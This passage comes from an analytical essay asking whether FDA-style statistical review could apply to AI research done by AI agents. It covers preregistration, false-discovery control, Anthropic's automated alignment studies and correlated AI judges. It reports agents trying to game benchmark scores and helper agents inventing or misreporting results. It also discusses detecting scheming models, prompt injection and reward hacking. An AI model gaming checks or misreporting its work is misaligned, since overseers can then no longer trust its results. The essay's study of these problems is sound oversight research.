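Vaccaro shows how far such choices can move a result. When people estimate a quantity, a number they have just seen tends to pull their answer towards it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. She tested for the same effect in nine AI models, using three background instructions, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score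 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a check on each other.

So the plan has to cover the robustness checks too. A developer that promises to test three models and reports all three has better evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that worked. A developer that doesn't want to rely on one arbitrary choice can also register the whole set of versions, with a rule for combining them.

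A plan can allow adjustments if it states the rule for making them. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers add more context to the prompt if models get less than 20 percent right in a pilot, and switch to harder questions from a reserve list if the models get more than 90 percent right.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers another kind of study, in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how much it helps them. Some of its 33 guidelines would apply more widely, such as keeping the same model version throughout a study and using a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims.

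The stricter threshold makes the most difference when few ideas work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas work, and each experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. With a threshold of 0.05, the developer would get positive results for 80 of the ideas that work and about 45 that don't, so 36 percent of its positive results would be false. With a threshold of 0.005, about 8 percent would be false, but experiments of the same size would detect 50 of the ideas that work instead of 80. The developer could detect more of them by running larger experiments, which is easier with AI models than with patients.

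The guidelines also tie the strength of a claim to how far outsiders have checked it. At a minimum, researchers disclose what they did. They can then share their data and code. An independent party can also confirm that the code reproduces the results and that the plan was complete and dated before data collection. For the strongest claims, outsiders must also try other analyses and repeat the study with new participants. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies more reliable.

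### Rehearsing in private

The economist John Horton and his colleagues have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that researchers need it most in such cases, because nothing else stops them from running version after version until one works.

The low cost of AI experiments also makes a plan easier to fake. A developer could run fifty versions in private, register the one that worked, and run it again as if for the first time. A drug sponsor can hardly do this, because it would have to hide a trial with hundreds of patients.

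In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot tests and attest that they have not yet collected data. She acknowledges that researchers can lie. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because the code for the final experiment contains no trace of the other 49 experiments, which would appear only in a complete run log.

Test data that the developer has never seen give better protection. If someone else withholds the data until the developer has frozen its method and its plan, the developer can't try them out on the data first. A held-out test like this is the closest counterpart of a confirmatory trial, because it tests a claim that the developer can no longer change on data that played no part in producing it. It works only once, because if the developer sees the score, improves the method and takes the test again, the first result has helped shape the method being tested.

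### Two thousand hypotheses overnight

Some automated research has no single claim to register. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, imagines a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If all 2,000 were false, about 100 would still look significant at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni method would require a p-value below 0.000025 for each hypothesis, and many real effects would not meet that threshold.

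Sargsyan's software instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those the system reports. With a limit of 5 percent, at most about ten of 200 reported findings should be false on average. This is a looser standard than the FDA's, which limits the chance of even one false claim in a trial.

The usual methods for controlling this rate need all the p-values at once, but an agent tests one idea and then decides what to try next. Sargsyan therefore uses a method called LORD, by Javanmard and Montanari, which judges each result as it arrives. LORD treats the permitted error as a budget. In Sargsyan's example the software starts with 0.005 and spends a little on every test, and the amount it spends is the threshold for that test's p-value. Each discovery adds 0.045 to the budget, which the software spends on later tests by the same schedule. The threshold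 for test *t* is

0.005 × *g*(*t*) + 0.045 × [the sum of *g*(*t* − *d*) over all earlier discoveries],

where *d* is the number of the test that produced the discovery. The schedule *g* starts at 0.0535, 0.0116 and 0.0099 and keeps shrinking, and all its values add up to 1, so the software never overspends. The table follows five attempts to improve a program that classifies wines, with p-values that Sargsyan made up to illustrate the method.

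| Test | Change to the program | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different kernel | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | Rescaled data | 0.048 | 0.0025 | Not significant |
| 3 | Different penalty | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32 | 0.0029 | Not significant |
| 5 | Fewer variables | 0.14 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

The second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 plus 0.0535 × 0.045, or about 0.0025. The p-value of 0.048 would have passed an ordinary 5 percent test. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each one at 5 percent gave a false discovery rate of 41 percent, while Sargsyan's software kept the rate near 1 percent.

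That is well below the 5 percent target, so the software is probably rejecting real effects that it could accept without exceeding the target. It is especially strict after a run of failures. If the first 99 tests find nothing, the threshold for the hundredth is about 0.000002, compared with 0.0005 for a Bonferroni correction over 100 tests. An agent using the software should therefore test its best ideas first.

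An FDA reviewer has to check whether the sponsor followed its plan. Sargsyan wants software to make departures from the plan impossible. In his system, a single function runs every test, sets the threshold and updates the budget, and a program can't do one of these without the others. The agent writes the code that improves the program but doesn't choose the statistical test. A separate component runs the agent's code in an environment that doesn't contain the validation data. The code could not open the data file even when Sargsyan gave it the exact location. But he has not yet connected this component to the rest of the system, and no such barrier can hide a public dataset that the agent can get elsewhere.

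A developer could still get around the accounting by restarting the software with a fresh budget, or by padding the list with hypotheses it already knows to be true. Ten easy discoveries in a row would raise the next threshold to about 0.005, almost 20 times its starting value. The overall share of false findings might stay low even if the only important finding was wrong. A reviewer would therefore have to read the list of hypotheses as well as the results, and an important claim would still need its own confirmatory test.

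However, a running budget could account for repeated trials, which drug regulation leaves out. The sponsors of gepirone faced no formal correction for running 13 trials, but if a laboratory kept one budget for a whole research programme, every attempt would use up some of it.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its problems is how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of it, in which a weak AI model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. They measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

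(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher gets 60 percent right, a student trained on correct labels gets 80, and a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 75, the gap recovered is 0.75. It would be 0 if the student trained on the teacher's labels did no better than the teacher.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment in which Anthropic gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 at best. The Claude agents worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, and cost about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.97.

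The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions and get a score back as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is the best result of a long search, as if a sponsor had tried hundreds of doses in phase 2 and reported the most successful one. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 0.23, but the same method would probably score lower on new questions.

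Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging solutions to maths problems and judging computer code. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned methods had recovered about half as much. The other method recovered 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding.

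Finally, Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, because they used only a simple way of reading the model's preferences.

### What a reviewer would accept

The right primary outcome depends on the claim. The interesting claim here is that agents can find methods that work beyond the data they searched on. To test that, the primary outcome in the plan should have been the best method's average score on maths and coding, with its settings frozen and the number of training runs stated. The plan should also have included a criterion for success, such as beating the best human-tuned method on both. The two reported scores average about 0.7, so the method might well have passed.

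Everything the agents did with the chat data would count as exploration, and so would Anthropic's comparison of different ways to organise the agents. Agents that started without separate research directions soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The plan's history section would have listed such trials, because a reader who sees only the most successful arrangement will overestimate what the next team is likely to achieve.

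The held-out tests were informative but not as clean as a confirmatory trial. Wen and colleagues had apparently run agents on the maths and coding data before deciding to hold them out. If they adjusted the settings using the same questions that produced the final scores, those scores are somewhat too high. All three tasks also used the same pair of small models, so the results don't establish whether the method would work with other models.

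A reviewer would also notice that the two accounts disagree about which method was tried on Sonnet 4. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well short of 0.97. If Wen and colleagues are right, the failure is weaker evidence against the best method, because nobody has reported trying that method on a production model.

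| Claim | A statistical reviewer's likely answer |
|---|---|
| The agents reached 0.97 on the chat data | Accept as a description of the search, but refuse as an estimate for new data |
| The best method works on other tasks | Accept provisionally for maths and, with a smaller effect, for coding, and ask for a repeat with frozen settings |
| The agents outperform human researchers | Refuse, because two people tuned known methods for a week while nine agents could invent new ones for 800 hours |
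| The methods improve production models | Refuse, because the only trial found no significant gain |

Anthropic says that the results do not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists, and it encourages other researchers to test agents' ideas on held-out data. But in the opening summary of the technical report, it makes the claim about outperforming human researchers without that caution.

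### Ten failures and a harder test

Anthropic's next study was closer to what a reviewer would want. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults of AI models to fix, such as deception and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each fault, a team of five agents devised training methods for a small model and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of how far it closed the gap to a perfect result on each benchmark, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

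Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results. The system froze the paper, and another AI model checked that the code matched it. The agents preregistered 1,601 methods this way across the ten faults, more than any drug company could. Preregistration keeps an agent from inventing a rationale later, but a typical team tries about 150 methods, so its best score still partly reflects luck. The frozen papers help a reviewer by recording how many methods the team tried.

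The share of the gap that the agents closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure its success. Each fault also had a withheld benchmark, which the operating system prevented the agents from accessing. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases.

Chen and colleagues then used the withheld benchmarks to choose among the leading methods for further tests, so they needed a new test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, which had played no part in the selection. In Petri, one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation, and also on larger models. This test is the closest either study comes to a confirmatory trial, but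 Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the provoker and the judge, so an outside reviewer might ask for a judge from another company.

Another experiment in the study shows why the withheld tests were necessary. Chen and colleagues let one team improve a model's resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and scored the team's work on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2 percent on a second and widened the gap by 12 percent on a third. Three larger teams working on harmful requests also produced methods that worked on the benchmark they had trained for but, on average, changed almost nothing on the rest.

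In both studies some agents tried to game the score, and Anthropic reports that it excluded the attempts it detected.

### Side effects and human rivals

The August study also claims that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities, but its criterion for this was too weak. A method failed only if the trained model's confidence interval on general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following fell entirely below the original model's. With a few hundred questions in each test, that usually required a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed.

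If training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all ten falling would be roughly 1 in 1,000. The real probability is somewhat higher because several faults shared the same original model, but chance is still a poor explanation. Siegel's warning about equivalence trials applies here, because imprecise measurement makes it easier to find no difference. A sponsor that claims its drug is no worse than another must say beforehand how large a loss would matter, then show that the real loss is smaller. Chen and colleagues concede that their check rules out only a collapse.

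The comparison with people was fairer than in April but still uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly, and the winning agent method came top of about 150 through luck as well as, perhaps, quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and decline to call it a direct comparison.

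Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference look larger. For deception, it reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers 20 percent. The 85 percent averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20 percent averages all six human proposals. Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. A reviewer would ask for a comparison of either the best idea from each side, after the same number of attempts, or a typical idea from each.

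The study ends with a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data on it in 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The main experiment used Petri as the final test, but in this trial Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the Petri score, so the result is exploratory until somebody confirms it with a different test.

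### Room to explore

Many researchers worry that fixing plans in advance would discourage the unplanned work that leads to surprising discoveries. Anthropic's first study partly supports this concern. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents did worse than when they could work as they liked. An agent with an untested assumption had to proceed to the full experiment, whereas an unrestricted agent would run a quick check first. These were informal results from the development of the system, but they suggest that planning every step in advance would considerably weaken the research.

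A plan doesn't have to cover every step. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory, and would have them confirm the findings that matter in a separate preregistered study. Drug companies already divide their work this way between phase 2 and phase 3. A developer could let its agents try anything and keep the logs, then choose a few findings, freeze the code and the claim for each, and test them once on withheld data. If the test turned up something unexpected, the developer would explore it and confirm it with other data.

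This takes time and computing, and each confirmation uses up test data that someone has to replace, so the developer can't confirm everything its agents find. It could reserve confirmation for results it means to publish as established or rely on in a safety decision. For the weak-to-strong methods, repeating one frozen method several times would probably have taken much less than the 800 hours of search that produced it.

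The labels also have to appear in the summary, because some people read nothing else. If Anthropic had followed the FDA's advice on drug labelling, it could have reported the 0.97 in the body of its April study, but the headline figures would have been 0.94 for maths and 0.47 for coding.

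## Which parts of drug review depend on slow, well-defined trials?

A plan like those used in drug trials would have suited Anthropic's two studies, because every method got a score and the researchers could hold back some test questions. But drug review also relies on features of drug trials that the FDA didn't have to arrange. A pill has the same ingredients after the trial as during it, and one patient's recovery rarely affects another's. Trials also cost so much that reviewers see few of them.

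In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether a government could license advanced AI models as it licenses drugs, and they doubt that the conditions for it exist yet. Their two main reasons are that a regulator might be unable to enforce testing, and that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks of drug trials. The second reason applies equally to checking whether a research finding is true.

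### A product that stays the same

A drug regulator knows what it is reviewing, because the law defines what counts as a new molecule. Thousands of patients have taken the same product, so the reviewer can pool their results. An AI model is less clearly defined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that its developer can train it further and other companies can build it into software that changes what it can do. Evidence about one version may therefore not apply to the next.

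Part of this problem is easy to solve for a research claim. A developer can store an exact copy of the model, code and data, and a reviewer who gets that copy has something more uniform than any batch of pills. The harder part is that the developer may replace the model before the review ends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a ten-month review of a finding about the first would end long after the second had replaced it.

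The developer therefore has to state which models a claim covers. "This training method made this model less sycophantic" stays true but is of little use once nobody runs the model. "This method makes language models less sycophantic" is more useful, but it needs tests on several models, preferably including one that did not exist when the developer chose the method. If the test takes hours, the developer can repeat it on every new model and publish the dated results. Drug companies seldom need to repeat a trial that often, and they could not do so with a trial that takes three years.

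### Outcomes and their substitutes

Patients want to live longer and feel better, but those outcomes can take years to measure. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine, most or all new drugs are now approved on the basis of surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth or a measure of blood sugar. A surrogate becomes credible when trials measure both the marker and the real outcome and find that treatments which improve one also improve the other. Amarin lost its agreement with the FDA because triglycerides had been tested this way in trials of other drugs, with discouraging results.

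AI benchmarks are surrogates too. If a model does well on coding problems, its developer can put it to work and see whether it writes good software. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such check exists for the most important safety claims. All four authors work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The claims concern whether an advanced AI system would act against people's wishes when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely put it in that position to find out. Researchers instead test the system's honesty, look for warning signs in its internal activity, and experiment on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the system itself.

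The dispute over amyloid was easier to settle. Dunn and Massie disagreed about whether removing plaques helped patients, and a large enough trial could have answered that by measuring patients' memory.

Bowkis and colleagues call a research task *fuzzy* if it has no clear standard of success, so that reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Researchers can't use an analysis plan to determine how much they can learn about a more capable model from an honesty test, even if the plan specifies how they will score it.

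Research agents may make such errors harder to spot. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain after training will tend to be those that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. Drug trials have hidden errors too, but outcomes such as a patient's death do not depend on what a reviewer would find convincing.

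Carpenter and Ezell also worry that nobody has a list of advanced AI's possible harms comparable to the one drug reviewers work from, let alone probabilities for the items on it. A drug reviewer knows to look for liver damage, for example, and doctors know how to measure it and what it leads to. AI companies often rely on *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but testers mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

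### Research that does have a score

These objections apply to only part of AI research. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, the main question is whether a measurement has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", people judge experiments and interpretations, and further experiments can prove them wrong. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

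Much of the work that makes AI models more capable belongs to the first group, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that such research is generally easy to measure. For example, agents have already worked on speeding up the training of a small language model, where a program records the time taken and the quality of the result. These measurements are cleaner than most outcomes in medicine because expectations don't affect them, whereas a patient who guesses that she got the drug may report less pain.

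Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second group, alongside biology and physics, and thinks people have a fairly good record of judging such work. Alignment researchers even have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. He is much less confident about conceptual work, which includes the overall argument that a system is safe to use.

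He and the British team disagree mainly about the middle group. Bowkis and colleagues think that work that looks measurable involves many small judgements, such as which kinds of misbehaviour to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation. Both descriptions fit Anthropic's August study. A reviewer could confirm that a training method improved the sycophancy score on a withheld benchmark, but reanalysing the scores would not show whether the benchmark captures the kind of flattery that harms users.

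The FDA also separates these questions. The statistical reviewer of Diclegis, for example, left clinicians to judge whether the drug's small effect mattered. AI research could divide the work the same way, with one reviewer checking the measurement and another judging what it means. The second reviewer's job would be harder than the clinicians', because doctors have long experience treating nausea, while nobody has experience managing an AI system more capable than its developers.

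### Grading open-ended work

Research that has no score needs a judge who knows the subject. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the main question of each paper, and it could not look up the answer because the paper was unpublished. The researchers who wrote the paper, having spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

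They did this with two papers. The question in the first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's internal numbers. The goal in the second was an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments.

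The first paper scored 2 and the second scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the graders found their opening ideas sensible. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that often used artificial or hand-picked data. The second agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

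David Africa, who graded the first paper, thought the results came from post hoc choices. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught each case before the final draft. The main agents also dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. A reviewer who checked only for selective reporting might therefore have passed both papers. Their faults were in the choice of data and in the reasoning, and a reviewer has to understand the question to see them.

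Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at such work. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, but newer models may do better.

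The study is stronger evidence about what it takes to judge a paper. Grading took days of work by people with rare expertise, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The verdicts were also easy to reach, because both papers were poor. Experts agree much less about borderline papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The analysts who reran the Diclegis data also got different answers, but they could compare their calculations line by line and see why.

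### What counts as one observation

A trial with 400 patients can support a claim about future patients because each patient is a separate test of the drug. AI experiments produce far more data, but the results may not all be separate tests.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten AI judges by giving each of five models two different sets of instructions. Each judge chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, for a total of 1,000 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the better and worse answers. But the judges often made the same mistake on the same pair, and treating each pair as one observation gives a p-value of 0.13. Across many such samples drawn from one set of questions, 28 percent gave a significant result with the first method but not the second. For mathematical questions, this happened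 in at most 2 percent of samples.

The first method is like measuring the blood pressure of 100 patients ten times each and reporting a trial of 1,000 patients. An FDA statistical reviewer would notice this quickly because the dataset identifies every patient. In AI research, the right unit to count depends on the claim. A developer who tests a training method on 5,000 questions with one model has a large sample of questions but only one model. Adding questions will make that model's score more precise, but it cannot show that the method works on other models.

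A developer also can't sample models at random, as a pollster samples voters. There are only a few families of advanced models, and their developers train them in similar ways on overlapping data. A trial's patients aren't a random sample of everyone with the disease either, but there are many of them, they vary in many ways, and the trial assigns the drug at random. The best substitute for random sampling is probably to test a method on models of different sizes from different companies, and to limit the claim to models like those.

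### Ten studies that agree

The same problem arises when a reviewer has many studies instead of many answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that a new model is not *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they will all be wrong. Each paper could be correct given its assumptions, but the overall conclusion could still be far too confident.

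A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance that the model is scheming is 10 percent before any tests. A study always clears an honest model, but it has a 30 percent chance of missing a scheming one. After one study finds nothing, the chance of scheming is

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) = 3.2 percent.

Nine more studies also find no evidence of scheming. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten missing a scheming model would be about 1 in 170,000, low enough for the developer to stop worrying.

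Now suppose the ten studies share a theory that has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, in which case all of them would miss the scheming. If the theory is right, each study has a 12.5 percent chance of missing it, independently of the others. One study alone still misses it 30 percent of the time, but all ten now miss it about 20 percent of the time. After ten reassuring studies, the chance of scheming is

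(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2 percent.

The last nine studies lowered the chance by only one percentage point. One more study with the same 30 percent chance of missing would lower it to 0.7 percent if it didn't depend on the theory.

Statisticians have a general formula for this loss. If *n* studies are equally precise and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

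*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

independent studies. Dickson and colleagues used the same expression to combine aducanumab's four outcomes. In the scheming example the correlation is 0.58, so the ten studies are worth 1.6. In the table, the last column combines ten studies that each have a p-value of 0.13.

| Correlation between errors | Ten studies are worth | A hundred studies are worth | Combined p-value of the ten |
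|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0.000002 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

However many studies a developer adds, together they provide no more evidence than 1 ÷ ρ independent studies, where ρ is the correlation between the developer's studies. If that correlation is 0.5, for example, a million studies provide less evidence than two independent ones.

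Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for whole studies by research agents, but several teams have measured it for AI models that judge answers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which made the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies therefore did not help much. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones helped more, doubling the group's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 models was worth only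 about two.

Studies by agents could be more or less correlated than these verdicts. A study involves many decisions, so two agents have more chances to make different choices. But the agents may use the same benchmarks and software, or build on each other's results. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to share more errors than human researchers do, because copies of one model have the same training.

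Drug regulators face a milder form of the problem. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials only if the errors are independent. Using different patients makes the random errors independent, but both trials can share a design flaw. For instance, if side effects reveal who is taking the drug, patients on placebo may report less improvement in both trials. The FDA's reviewers can look for such flaws by reading two protocols. A reviewer of a hundred studies by AI agents would have to find out which assumptions the studies share, and some of those assumptions may not be written down. The reviewer would usually learn more by asking for one study that uses a different method than by asking for ten more that use the same one.

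### Few claims, each expensive

The FDA approved 174 new drugs from 2011 to 2015, about 35 a year, and 210 from 2018 to 2021, a little over 50 a year. It also reviews drugs that it rejects and new uses for old ones, but its statisticians can still spend months on each application.

Research by AI agents differs in scale from drug trials, although counting agents or experiments exaggerates the difference. In Anthropic's August study, agents registered 1,601 methods, but the main results concerned the best method for each of ten faults. The other methods are more like the compounds that a drug company tries in the laboratory and abandons, which the FDA doesn't review either.

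If a developer ran 100 teams of agents all year, and each project took five days and cost about $18,000, as Anthropic's April study did, the teams would finish 7,300 projects for roughly $130 million. If one project in a hundred produced a claim the developer wanted to publish as established, there would be 73 claims to review, more than the FDA's yearly number of new drugs. One expert spending three days on each claim could check them all in about a year. Checking all 7,300 projects at that rate would take about 100 people. A large company could afford that, but it would struggle to find reviewers who knew each question as well as the authors in the shadow evaluations did.

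A confirmatory trial takes years and a lot of money, so companies usually drop their weakest drugs before starting one. This also improves the quality of the claims that reach the FDA. The next table shows why this matters, assuming tests that detect 80 percent of real effects and pass 2.5 percent of useless ideas.

| Share of tested ideas that work | Positive results per 1,000 ideas | Share of positive results that are real |
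|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 413 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 103 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 33 | 24% |

The usual significance threshold works well for drugs partly because sponsors can't afford to test hundreds of hopeless ones. If an agent can test an idea for a few dollars, it makes sense to try ideas that will probably fail, but then most of the findings that pass the same threshold will be false. A stricter threshold or a second test on new data would fix this at little cost.

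Expensive trials are also hard to hide, unlike experiments that AI agents run in private. Carpenter and Ezell note that hospitals, funders and outside statisticians know about a drug trial, and that the sponsor has registered the drug with the FDA.

### Months for review

The FDA normally takes six to ten months to review a new drug, after trials that may have lasted several years. In the shadow evaluations, the agents worked for six days and the grading also took days, so checking the work took about as long as doing it. That would be tolerable for a few important claims, but reviewers checking a whole research programme would fall behind almost at once, even with AI systems to help them.

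Parts of a review of AI research could go much faster than a review at the FDA. A reviewer could rerun an agent's code the same afternoon, and would not have to travel to hospitals to compare records. It takes longer to understand an unfamiliar argument and decide which of its assumptions to doubt. METR spent 11 weeks investigating essentially one question at Anthropic. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flood of research could push people to review each piece quickly and miss more errors.

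One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have fewer to check. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original work, and the summary would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. But a good score would show only that the new studies preserved the old conclusions. If the original studies shared a mistaken assumption, an accurate summary would probably contain it too.

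### Correcting a mistake later

The FDA can approve a drug on incomplete evidence partly because it can later demand another trial, add a warning or take the drug off the market. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

Most AI researchers can correct their mistakes much faster. If a new training method doesn't work, the next team to use it will probably find out within weeks. Carlsmith points out that an error in capabilities research typically leads to a failed training run, after which the developer tries again. Strictly reviewing every such claim would therefore waste effort, because researchers will discover many of the false ones through ordinary use.

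If a developer wrongly concludes that an AI model is safe and gives it important work, the harm itself may be the first clear evidence of the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research therefore can't rely on trial and error the way physics does. Their argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible damage. People still find many faults in current models through ordinary use, and developers fix them. Approving a dangerous drug can also kill people before anyone notices, as the deaths after treatment with Elevidys showed, but the harm is limited to people who take the drug and ends when doctors stop giving it.

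Withdrawing a model may also fail to remove the danger. A rejected drug goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. Carpenter and Ezell note that someone could steal an unreleased AI model, or build a similar one, and use it unsafely. So a reviewer of safety claims may need to finish before the developer trains or uses the model, whereas the FDA can usually wait until a company wants to sell its drug.

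### The largest experiments

Carpenter and Ezell think some of these conditions could eventually be met, especially if governments try out lighter rules and learn from them. The cost of training advanced models could also help. The largest training runs need large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power could notice these runs even if the developer didn't disclose them. If costs keep rising, only a few developers will be able to afford such runs, and a regulator could keep track of those developers. Cheaper training methods would make oversight harder.

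The largest AI experiments resemble drug trials in that they are few, slow and expensive, and the developer has to plan them in advance. A reviewer would have time to agree on the outcome and the analysis before the run began, as the FDA does in a special protocol assessment. The developer could not secretly repeat the experiment until it liked the result. Replaying the experiment to check it would cost too much, so an agreed plan would matter more. For the thousands of small experiments that agents run overnight, complete logs and new test data would be more practical.

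Carpenter and Ezell also note that drug regulation began without large samples or well-understood risks. In 1906 the federal government could act against drugs only after they were on sale, and its later powers developed along with statistics and trial methods. European regulators, who once asked for less evidence than the FDA, gradually became stricter. AI evaluation could develop similarly, starting with duties to register models and report tests. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and regulators learned a good deal from disasters. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI failures might leave no chance to recover.

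## Who would review AI research, and with what access and authority?

FDA statisticians can't reject a drug, but drug companies answer their questions because the agency will not approve a drug without the data. AI developers can publish a research finding, or rely on it themselves, without showing anyone the run logs behind it. An outsider who wants to check the finding needs either the developer's permission or a law that requires the developer to give access.

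### What makes an FDA reviewer independent

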